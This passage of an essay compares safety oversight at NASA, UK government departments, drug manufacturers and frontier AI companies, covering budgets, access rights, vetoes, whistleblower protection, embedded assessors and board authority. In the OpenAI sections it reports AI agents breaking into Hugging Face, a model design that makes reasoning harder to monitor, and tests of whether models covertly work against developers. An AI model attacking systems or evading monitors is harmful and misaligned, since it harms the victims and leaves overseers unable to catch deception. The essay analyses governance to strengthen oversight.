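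The administrator is therefore at the top of both chains, so the arrangement protects an engineer from a programme manager much better than from the administrator. Military Aerospace's *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* lists four principles for technical authority from NASA's outside safety panel: independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards, adequate resources and sustained commitment from leaders. By including the last, the panel seems to accept that the authority still needs support from above.

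The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Standing Review Board Practices* (2025) found that independence can weaken after a reform. It examined the expert boards that assess the agency's programmes and projects. The auditors found that documents were missing and that the directorates running the missions had completed some steps late or not at all. They attributed these faults to a lack of independent oversight after NASA decentralised the assessments. Standing review boards are not technical authorities, so the audit does not show whether the 2003 recommendation worked. But it suggests that somebody outside the programmes has to keep checking that independent reviews happen.

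### OpenAI's computing promise

For a team that studies large AI models, computing power can matter more than salaries. In July 2023 OpenAI created its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. The company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike.

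Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024) and wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. A few days later Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported from unnamed sources that the company had never delivered the promised share. According to Quartz's summary, OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down requests for chips, and the team's allocation had never come close to 20%. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz.

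Most of this account depends on anonymous sources, although Leike supported part of it in posts under his own name. An exact figure is harder to establish. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* attributes an estimate of 1–2% to a New Yorker investigation, but it is a short second-hand summary and deserves little weight. Superalignment was a research team and was not responsible for checking product launches, so it was not strictly an oversight function. The case is still relevant because a team that tests models for dangerous capabilities needs the same chips and competes with the same product teams for them.

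The promise would have been difficult to enforce even with goodwill on both sides. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power when it makes such a promise, and reserves 20 for safety. Two years later, the company has 400 units. Outsiders who heard "20%" might expect the safety team to have 80, but it still has 20, which is now 5% of the total. If the promise meant 20 units in all, spread over four years, the team would get only five a year. The company could claim to have kept its promise in either case.

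A computing budget should therefore state a quantity, such as a number of hours per quarter on a named type of chip. The company should reserve those hours before product teams book theirs, and hold some back for unplanned investigations. Each month the directors should see how many hours the safety team requested, received and used. Any cut during the year should need their approval, as with the audit budget. If the company's models are growing quickly, the directors need to raise the quantity, because a test that took a hundred hours last year may take a thousand this year.

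Neither group got the resources it needed, even though nobody was removed from a protected post in either case. NASA's safety managers kept their jobs, and Sutskever was a director of OpenAI when it made the promise. A budget that the board controls would help more than formal rank, but the directors would have to notice when the money or chips did not arrive.

### Access to records, systems and people

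While Columbia was in orbit, the engineers studying the foam strike asked for pictures of the shuttle to see whether the foam had damaged the wing. Programme managers refused because they saw no need for them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board explained that the engineers then had to prove there was a danger without the pictures that might have shown it. The Board argued that the managers should have had to prove the shuttle was safe.

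A right of access should put the burden of justification on the person who refuses it. The head of safety should be able to read any file within her mandate without first showing that it contains something alarming, because she can only know that after reading it. A manager who wants to withhold a file should have to give a specific reason in writing.

A safety or audit team should have access to drafts and raw test results as well as finished reports. At an AI company, the team also needs to use the systems themselves. For example, a tester may need a version of the model without its safeguards to find out what users could do if they got past them. The Columbia board similarly thought that in a strong safety culture, NASA's safety experts would have had the authority to test the wing panels' resistance to foam, as the board itself did after the accident.

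Access to people is the easiest kind of access to neglect. An engineer who speaks to the safety team with a manager present may give only the official answer. The charter should let the team interview any employee or contractor in private and without asking the manager first.

Lawyers can narrow even a broad legal right of access by how they interpret it. US law gave inspectors general access to all of their departments' records, but in 2015 lawyers at the Justice Department concluded that this did not always include material from grand juries, wiretaps and consumer credit reports. Congress passed a law in 2016 to restore the access. A company's general counsel could make a similar argument about "all relevant records", and the head of safety could not turn to a legislature to reverse it. It is safer to list the exceptions in the charter and have the audit committee's chair settle disputes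 about them.

Some restrictions on access are reasonable. Employees' medical records rarely matter to a model review, and copying a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, creates a security risk. The company can usually deal with that risk by having the reviewer work on a secure machine that logs activity and blocks downloads. Security concerns should normally affect how the team gets access and should rarely be a reason to deny it.

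The procedure for handling a refusal also needs deadlines. Suppose the head of safety asks in writing for a set of test results. The manager has two working days to provide them or explain the refusal. If the head objects, the chief executive has two working days to decide, and then the chair of the audit committee has two more. If the request concerns the chief executive's own conduct, it goes straight to the chair. The three stages take at most six working days. At two weeks each, they would take six weeks, more than a third of the roughly 110 days that Gomez and colleagues give as the interval between major model releases.

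The project should not pass its next milestone until somebody has settled the request. Otherwise, the manager can gain by waiting. The head should also record refusals that the manager later reversed. One request that arrives three days late means little, but twenty from the same department may give the directors reason to ask questions.

### Four grades of power

Money and access help an internal safety or audit function find problems, but its effect on a decision depends on how much power it has over that decision. These powers fall into four grades, and the stronger ones tend to take more time.

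| Power | What the function can do | Cost in speed | What a determined leader can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Give its view before the decision | Very little | Ignore the advice |
| Delay | Hold the decision for a fixed time | At most the length of the hold | Wait until the hold ends |
| Recorded override | Insist on a written order before work proceeds | Usually hours or days | Sign the order and answer for it |
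| Veto | Stop the work until it meets the standard | No fixed limit | Replace the head, or redefine what needs approval |

Advice works well when the leader wants to hear it. It is also appropriate for minor questions, because a company that required formal approval for every small change would soon start bypassing the process. But a leader can ignore advice and leave little record of doing so, and if an accident follows, the leader and the adviser may disagree about whether the adviser gave a clear warning.

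The power to delay a launch is more useful if somebody else can act before the delay ends. If the head of safety can hold a launch for ten working days, the directors have time to read her finding and meet, provided they are told about it. Otherwise the chief executive launches two weeks later. He can also shorten the hold in practice by submitting half-finished papers early, so the ten days should start only when the head has the material she asked for. The Columbia board found that managers at times disregarded safety "time outs", so a hold also needs a practical means of enforcement, such as a release system that will not run without the head's approval.

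### Recorded override: UK ministerial directions

Ministerial directions are the best-documented form of recorded override. The permanent secretary, the most senior official in a UK government department, is usually also its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for its spending. The accounting officer checks whether the spending in major proposals is lawful and within the agreed budget, proper, good value for money, and feasible.

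The government's collection *Ministerial Directions* sets out the procedure. An accounting officer who thinks a proposal fails a standard first tries to resolve the problem with the minister. If the minister still wants to proceed, the officer asks for a written direction. The officer then carries out the policy, and the minister becomes accountable for the decision to spend the money. In Northern Ireland, where the Department of Finance runs a similar system, the test for when to ask is whether the officer could justify the proposal if asked to defend it.

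The direction also goes to people whom the minister does not control. The department informs the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, and the matter then goes to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. Since 2011 the government has normally published directions. According to HM Treasury, if a direction has to stay confidential, the accounting officer sends it to the chairs of the Public Accounts Committee and of the committee that oversees the department, and explains why it is confidential and when that is likely to end.

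For a long time ministers issued few directions. Hansard (1999), the official record of Parliament, gives 28 known to the Treasury between 1981 and February 1999, but until December 1994 departments did not have to report those about value for money. In a later answer, HM Treasury counted 41 published since April 2011, of which permanent secretaries or their acting replacements had requested 38. Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* (2021) gives seven for 2018, five for 2019 and 19 for 2020. HM Treasury's *Ministerial Powers* (2026) confirms that the Treasury does not publish information on confidential directions, so nobody outside government can work out a full total.

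Ministers can issue many directions without quarrelling with officials. Most of the 2020 directions concerned support for businesses during the pandemic. Officials could not promise that emergency schemes would give good value, but ministers had strong reasons to go ahead anyway. In such cases, a direction lets an official be honest about a risk without blocking a policy that may well be right.

The procedure does not stop a determined minister. In June 2015 ministers directed officials to fund Kids Company, a charity for vulnerable children, despite an objection about value for money. The charity collapsed that August. In 2018 the head of the education department warned that preparations for new technical qualifications called T-levels were too rushed, and the education secretary ordered him to continue. An unofficial guide to the civil service, also called *Ministerial Directions*, records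 that only 1,029 students took part when the courses began in 2020, and that the government later delayed several more courses.

Most of the benefit probably comes before a direction is issued, when a minister would rather change a plan than sign for it. The Institute for Government (2021) says that ministers warned that a plan would need a direction normally choose another option. This is plausible, but no list of directions shows how many plans ministers dropped. Peter Riddell, then at the institute, told Civil Service World that a direction also protects permanent secretaries when they appear before a parliamentary committee.

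All of this depends on an official being willing to ask. Amyas Morse, then head of the National Audit Office, warned in its *Accountability to Parliament for taxpayers’ money* that officials' duty to support ministers was increasingly outweighing their concern for value for money. He blamed this partly on ministers' greater involvement in civil service appointments and on the growing influence of special advisers. A permanent secretary who expects to lose the next promotion by objecting may decide that a doubtful project is just acceptable. Officials' willingness to ask has mattered more since April 2026, when HM Treasury's *Reforms to spending control and accountability framework* (2026) gave departments and their accounting officers more responsibility for controlling spending.

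An AI company could adapt the procedure quite easily. The head of safety writes a page naming the standard that a planned release does not meet. If the chief executive wants to proceed, he signs a reply giving his reasons. Both documents go to two non-executive directors before the release, and under the rules an order has no effect until the directors have received it. The Institute for Government notes that the government published the Kids Company direction 17 days after ministers issued it. The directors could do much less if they learned of an order that long after a model launch.

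This takes a confident chief executive about an hour of work. But one who wants to launch almost regardless of the consequences will sign, and if the directors agree with him or are afraid of him, the record will matter only after something has gone wrong.

### Veto: quality units in drug plants

American drug manufacturers have to accept a stronger check. A federal regulation, 21 CFR 211.22, requires each to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, containers, labels and finished drugs. The unit also approves the procedures and specifications that affect a drug's quality. The company must make adequate laboratory facilities available to the unit and let it review production records, so the unit has some of the resources and access it needs to use its veto.

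Suppose a sample from a batch of tablets contains too little of the active ingredient. The quality unit investigates. If it finds that a laboratory mistake caused the result, it can order a new test. If the tablets really are too weak, it rejects the batch. The production manager can propose reprocessing them, but the unit must approve that too. The chief executive cannot lawfully overrule the unit and ship the tablets.

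Much of this veto's force comes from the law. A drug made in breach of the manufacturing rules counts as adulterated, and shipping it is an offence. Executives can be personally liable even if they intended no harm. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a food company's president under the same Act after inspectors found rodents in a warehouse. No such law enforces a veto that a company creates for itself, so a chief executive who breaks the company's rule may be accountable only to the directors.

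A veto can also cause much longer delays than a recorded override. A batch may sit in storage for weeks while the unit investigates, and patients may go without a scarce medicine. Manufacturers can tolerate these delays partly because they agree specifications before production starts, so most rejections are based on a measured result. AI companies have fewer agreed measures of whether a model is safe, so a veto may rest on one person's judgment of ambiguous tests, and the product team will have more reason to call it arbitrary. Writing the criteria before anyone has seen the results would make the veto easier to defend.

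A determined leader can still get round a quality unit in several ways. One is to keep testing until a sample passes, though a federal judge ruled in *United States v. Barr Laboratories* (1993) that a company could not retest indefinitely to get rid of a bad result. Another is to replace the head of quality with someone more obliging, since the regulation does not say who appoints or dismisses that person. The unit's veto therefore still needs the protections on appointment and removal. A chief executive at an AI company might also call a public launch a "research preview" and claim that only full releases need approval, so the rule should define a release by who can use the model and what it can do.

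### Does a veto spoil the watchdog's independence?

Many auditors would object that a function with a veto becomes one of the decision-makers. If the head of safety approves a launch and the model then causes harm, she has a reason to defend her approval when she should be looking for the mistake. Product managers may also take less care because they expect the safety team to catch problems. The head of safety may also reject too many launches, because people will blame her for an accident but seldom for delaying a useful product.

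The objection is right about internal audit, because an auditor who approved a release cannot review it impartially. NASA had a similar problem before the Columbia accident. One division chief at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters at critical points in the safety process. Before each launch, he organised a safety review that, in the accident investigation board's view, required him to assess his own activities.

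The objection is much weaker for second-line teams. They already take part in decisions, and even without a veto, an adviser whose recommendation the company followed has something to defend after an accident. These teams mainly need independence from the people responsible for cost and schedule, and a veto does not take that away. A drug company's quality unit, for example, decides only whether a batch meets the standard, not which drugs to develop or what the sales targets are. If its pay does not depend on output, it gains nothing from shipping a bad batch.

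The Columbia board studied organisations that combined safety work with real authority. In the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, a technical authority separate from the programme managers was responsible for safety and controlled waivers. The programme had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently verified rockets for the US Air Force, wrote a formal letter when a rocket was ready. The board reported failure rates of 2.9% for launches with this check and 14.6% for commercial launches. But the rockets and budgets may have differed too, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of independent verification, let alone that of a veto. The examples do suggest that people can share responsibility for a decision and still be rigorous about safety.

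It makes sense to give the veto to a second-line safety team and have internal audit review how the team uses it. The auditors can check whether the team applied its criteria consistently, in approvals as well as refusals. If the safety head starts approving everything, the auditors can tell the directors without criticising decisions they made themselves. The product team should still make the case that its model is safe, so that it doesn't treat getting approval as its only safety task.

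A veto suits a short list of steps that are difficult to reverse, such as publishing a model's weights, because a company cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. A recorded override is probably enough for a limited release that engineers can withdraw the same day. A company can add a short delay to either, to give the directors time to read the papers.

Someone must also be able to lift a mistaken veto. If the chief executive can do this alone, the veto only ensures that the override is recorded, so the power should belong to the non-executive directors, who should vote in writing and give their reasons. At OpenAI, a board committee can itself require the company to halt a release. Directors with powers like these need a way to meet within a day or two. If they meet only once a quarter, a mistaken veto could delay a launch by three months, and the chief executive would have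 a good argument for abolishing the veto power.

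## Protecting staff who raise findings

The head of safety rarely discovers a problem herself. An engineer notices an odd test result, or an analyst finds that a monitoring system missed something, and tells a manager, who decides whether to pass it on. If that manager can easily fire the employee who reported it, the finding may never reach the head of safety, however well the rules protect her own job.

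Executives can also hear a warning and take it no further. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which twenty House Democrats, citing The New York Times, recount such a case. Months before OpenAI's AI agents broke into the software company Hugging Face in July 2026, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. This account is third-hand, but the same exchange could happen at any company with a launch date. Staff in that position need a way to reach a board director and some assurance that they won't lose their jobs for using it.

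### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni studied how well people can monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Wang co-led the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

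Their work involved outsiders and controversial subjects. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, had investigated the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing down the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies called for such a slowdown in an open letter that July.

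The trouble seems to have begun in early September with a press article about a design in OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, that improved performance but made the model's reasoning harder for people to see. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and tried to trace the source. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that security staff called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had switched on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with an outside safety researcher, whom Constantin names as Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

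OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a 9 October statement in which the company's research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond anything the researchers had described, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI also told KJZZ, for *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It has not said publicly what information was involved.

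The researchers deny leaking anything. Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that the only reason anyone gave him was "the way I communicated with METR", which was part of his job. Balesni says OpenAI objected to how much he spoke to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. Wang says the company dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She had received access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

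Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their case in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies that they published on 8 October. They addressed it to the internal Safety Advisory Group, the Mission Advisory Council, and the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety for the OpenAI Foundation's board. Without seeking their jobs back, they asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

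### Where the two accounts conflict

Both sides agree that OpenAI investigated the three before dismissing them, and Wang accepts that she opened the email. The company also says it strongly agrees with the letter's recommendations, which made it hard for the researchers to win a public argument about them.

The main dispute is over what the three shared and whether anyone had authorised it. Korbak and colleagues write that they never knowingly exceeded their job mandates, and that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI describes those policies as clear. Balesni says he removed sensitive details from documents before he shared them and checked with his managers. Both sides could be partly right if the company had a clear general rule against sharing secrets but had never said how it applied to a colleague whose job was to brief investigators.

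Accounts of the reason for the dismissals also differ. Korbak says it was his contact with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. But according to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, people familiar with the matter had told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI suspected the three of giving confidential information to an outside safety organisation.

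The timing is consistent with either retaliation or a leak inquiry. OpenAI dismissed the researchers two days after its president signed a White House accord that committed AI companies to use an outside auditor or evaluator, and about five weeks after METR's report embarrassed the company. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by people who help AI whistleblowers, treats this sequence as damning. However, a leak inquiry that began after an article in early September could also have ended around 1 October. Korbak believes he lost his job for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents. Balesni seems less certain of the motive. In a post quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, he wrote that part of him hoped it was only a badly run investigation by tired and paranoid people.

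Outsiders can't settle the question on this evidence. The researchers have explained themselves in far more detail than OpenAI, so their account is easier to check, but it may still be incomplete. OpenAI may have a legal or ethical reason to keep personnel evidence private.

None of the three bodies appears to have answered the letter publicly or reviewed the dismissals. The known replies came from research leaders, who are part of the management whose decision the researchers were questioning. On 29 October, the House Democrats sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. The questions included what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this was grounds for dismissal. No answer appears to have been published.

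The dismissals could discourage other staff even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. An engineer deciding whether to report a problem knows that three respected colleagues lost their jobs after talking to outsiders, but not what they did wrong. He may therefore avoid conduct that the company would allow.

### Reviewing dismissals and giving written reasons

A company could prevent much of the uncertainty about why a safety employee was dismissed if someone outside management reviewed each such dismissal before it took effect. The reviewer could see confidential evidence without publishing it, and staff would not have to decide whether to believe the company or their former colleague.

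Suppose the security team at an AI company suspects a researcher of leaking a model's design. The company suspends her access to the design that day but keeps paying her. Within three working days it tells her in writing what information it thinks she shared, with whom and when, and which rule this broke. After she replies, a lawyer who does no other work for the company examines the evidence and reports to a non-executive director within ten working days. The company can dismiss her only if the director agrees in writing.

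The lawyer should also find out whether other employees did the same thing and kept their jobs. If ten engineers used disappearing messages with outsiders and the company dismissed only the one who had criticised a launch, the director has good reason to refuse. The researcher's complaint of retaliation is much weaker if the company has dismissed product engineers for the same conduct.

Written reasons hold the company to one account. A manager who says only that trust has broken down can later claim to have meant a leak, an email or an unsanctioned chat, and the employee can't answer all three. According to Hindustan Times, none of the three OpenAI researchers received a written explanation of what information they had allegedly mishandled. OpenAI could have given each of them one without discussing their cases in public.

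A company may see a disadvantage in giving a specific reason for a dismissal. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. thezvi thought the company looked worse because it had told Aschenbrenner exactly what he had done wrong. If that's right, a vague reason can protect a company's reputation better than a precise one, so the directors should require precision instead of leaving the choice to the company's lawyers.

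Searching a safety researcher's phone could reveal the names of colleagues who raised concerns in confidence. A non-executive director should therefore approve any such search in advance and limit it to the suspected leak. Someone outside the security team should remove unrelated messages before managers see the results.

These rules have drawbacks. A review delays the dismissal of someone who really is selling secrets, although the suspension protects the company in the meantime. Employees facing dismissal for poor work might also claim to be safety staff. The company can avoid most of those disputes by listing the protected posts beforehand, including posts outside the safety team that involve running tests or monitoring models.

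### Rules for talking to outside evaluators

Employees need to know which conversations could get them fired. OpenAI's research leaders promised on 9 October to be "extremely forgiving of our team making good-faith mistakes". An engineer can't safely rely on that promise without knowing who will decide whether a mistake was in good faith.

Written rules can make either sharing or withholding information the default for employees. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that METR's staff would have "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal tools. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, which include model architectures, the internal designs of its models. When METR asks a question, an employee therefore only has to check whether the answer falls into one of those categories. If withholding were the default,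 the employee would have to find someone willing to give permission, and a manager could stop an awkward conversation by not replying.

The rules should also name a person who answers questions about unclear cases within a working day, preferably someone who does not run a product. If that person approves a disclosure, the company shouldn't be able to punish the employee for it. Any change to the rules should apply only from the day staff receive it. Korbak and colleagues complained that conduct that was normal one month seemed to have become grounds for dismissal the next.

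Disappearing messages limit what a thief can find on a stolen phone, but they also destroy evidence that could clear an employee accused of a leak. If the company provides a secure channel for talking to evaluators and keeps the messages for a year under the control of someone outside management, a reviewer can later check what an employee sent. Staff would still need a separate, private way to report misconduct, since few people will accuse an executive in a channel that the company records.

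### Anonymous reports and legal protection

Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to let certain employees report serious dangers or breaches of the Act anonymously. The developer must update the person who reported at least monthly, and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the developer must not share it with that person.

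The Act also forbids retaliation, and it bars company rules and contracts that would prevent a protected report. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from one incident. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking.

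An employee who sues has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. These rules reduce the difficulty of proving motive, which limits bans on retaliation against the head of a function.

The list of people who may receive a protected report is much narrower. It includes the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not include outside evaluators such as METR. If Korbak sued, his internal warnings about monitoring might well be protected, provided he reasonably thought the danger was specific and substantial enough, but his conversations with METR probably would not be. A company that invites outside evaluators in could use its employment contracts to give reports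 to them the same protection.

The quarterly timetable is also slow for a company that releases a major model every few months. It would be better to send a copy of each report straight to a named non-executive director, through a service that the security team doesn't run. Even then, anonymity is hard to keep in a small field. If only four people understand a monitoring test, managers can narrow down who wrote a report about it to those four. The ban on retaliation therefore has to protect people whose managers have identified them.

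Anthropic made related promises in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff can anonymously report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The company also promised a separate policy on reporting non-compliance, which would protect staff who make reports from retaliation. Complaints about the officer's own conduct go to one or more directors instead.

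This exception handles the most obvious conflict of interest. However, the Responsible Scaling Policy itself specifies only who receives the complaint, so the directors still have to find someone to investigate it. A director without staff might well ask the company's lawyers, who work with the officer every week. The directors should choose an outside investigator before anyone needs one. The exception may also be too narrow, because the officer oversees the whole policy. A complaint that Anthropic tested a model badly may reflect on the officer's work without mentioning the officer. The officer could routinely send all such complaints to a director.

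Federal protection remains a proposal. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill went to the Senate committee that handles labour law, which had not voted on it by the end of 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report concerns to regulators, Congress or supervisors. A person who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, go to court if the department took too long, and win reinstatement and double back pay. The House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers, which suggests that employees still lacked this protection in October 2026.

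### Embedded assessors

An embedded assessor works for an outside organisation and has ongoing access inside an AI company to check its safety work. The company's chief executive can't threaten assessors' jobs because another employer pays them, but they depend on the company's employees to tell them where to look.

On 12 September 2026, Altman promised to match Anthropic's plan for outside evaluators. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and thezvi describes their tasks in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

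| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | A team of six for four months, with a list of approved employees |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results about models used only internally |
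| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* explains that if anyone else contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. If an engineer who isn't on the list writes to Apollo about a monitoring failure that nobody recorded, OpenAI may learn that he has something to report before he can report it. After what happened in October, he could easily decide not to write. Wang has said she fears that employees will be too afraid to tell the auditors what is going on.

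Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors' tasks are very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Korbak called Altman's earlier promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

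OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and can ask the company for a formal statement about what they have learned informally. No law required OpenAI to admit any of these organisations, and their access to unreleased models, training records and monitoring systems is substantial. The critics are still right that an employee would have much more access. A pilot of a few months could reasonably begin with a narrow technical task, but that doesn't explain why the company needs to know which engineers want to talk.

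The rules on publication are better than those on conversation. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from them, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly. Companies had more direct control in an earlier exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), where the participating developers approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

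Anthropic's arrangement with METR looks more open, since employees may share anything outside the excluded categories. Its openness in practice will depend on how broadly Anthropic interprets those categories and whether employees believe they can share what it allows.

OpenAI could keep its list for planned interviews and still let any employee approach an assessor in confidence. The assessor would hear the concern, then ask the company for records on the subject without naming the employee. If a conversation touched on an excluded subject, the assessor would stop and take the question to a named director. Assessors should also pick some interviewees at random from the staff directory, so that meeting an assessor doesn't mark an employee as a critic.

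### What a company can reasonably keep secret

AI companies have secrets to protect. The design of a leading model may be worth billions of dollars to a competitor, and a foreign government might want it too. Police arrested a man for allegedly bugging a sensitive meeting room at OpenAI weeks before the dismissals became public, according to The Free Press Journal. Assessors who work with several developers could unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Anthropic otherwise told its staff to share information, but it withheld model architectures from METR because it saw a high risk of leaks.

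A model's architecture can be a safety problem. Korbak and Balesni were worried about designs that make a model's reasoning harder to read. An assessor who can't learn about the architecture may not know which tests have become unreliable, and an employee who tells the assessor why may be breaking the rule that protects the company's most valuable secret.

Employees can often describe a model's dangers without revealing its design. They might tell an assessor how many fewer cases of deception monitors catch in a new model without saying what changed in its structure. OpenAI has published an assessment acknowledging that Astra is harder to monitor, as Koch notes, so it evidently didn't regard that fact as a secret. A company should therefore list the technical details that staff must not share, and state that test results, incidents and monitoring failures are not on the list.

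When an assessor needs to see the design, the company can show it on a secure machine to one or two named people who have agreed not to work for a competitor for a year. If the company still refuses, a non-executive director should decide whether the refusal stands, and the assessor should be free to report that the company refused.

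## Who can overrule the chief executive at frontier AI companies

A non-executive director can protect a researcher or settle a dispute over secrets only if the chief executive has to accept the director's decision. At a frontier AI company, the hardest case is the release of a new model. If safety staff conclude two weeks before launch that a model is too risky to release, and the chief executive disagrees, anyone assessing the company needs to know who decides, who else hears about the dispute before the launch, and whether any of them can stop the launch.

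OpenAI and Anthropic have each set up an unusual body with authority over the chief executive, and both have published enough for outsiders to follow most of the steps in a dispute with the chief executive. OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive, but he was back within four days.

### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, because he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. The board had the legal power to do this because a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's commercial arm at the time, and investors had no vote on who ran it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributes Altman's return to an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them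 jobs. Most of the directors who had voted to remove Altman then left the board.

The directors could have stood by their decision, but the company might then have lost nearly all its staff. Employees had reasons to side with Altman. Many admired him, the board had explained its decision in one vague sentence, and the crisis threatened a planned sale of employees' shares.

An independent review found that the board removed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of a concern about AI safety. The case is therefore a poor example of a chief executive defeating a safety team, although people often cite it as one. But the review was overseen by two directors who joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI published only a summary. Stokel-Walker notes that people still dispute what happened in the boardroom.

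Whatever the cause, the board's legal power didn't last once staff and investors opposed it. A board that dismissed a chief executive over an ambiguous safety test might well have more trouble, since many of the company's engineers could interpret the test differently. Directors who want to be able to use this power should have an interim chief executive in mind and reasons they can give employees on the day of the dismissal.

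It would also help if directors had a smaller power than dismissing the chief executive, such as halting a single model. Staff would keep their boss and their shares, so they would have little reason to threaten to resign, and investors would lose some revenue for a few weeks. Directors are therefore more likely to use such a power, and to succeed when they do. OpenAI's board committee now has a power of this kind.

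### A disputed release at OpenAI

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public mission alongside shareholders' profits. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns 26% of the corporation. OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general confirms that the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the corporation.

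The same memorandum gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee the authority to require changes to safety procedures and to halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. If the committee could halt only models that missed those thresholds, a chief executive could get around it by loosening a threshold or choosing an easier test. Altman can't cancel the committee's power alone, because OpenAI agreed to it with a state official.

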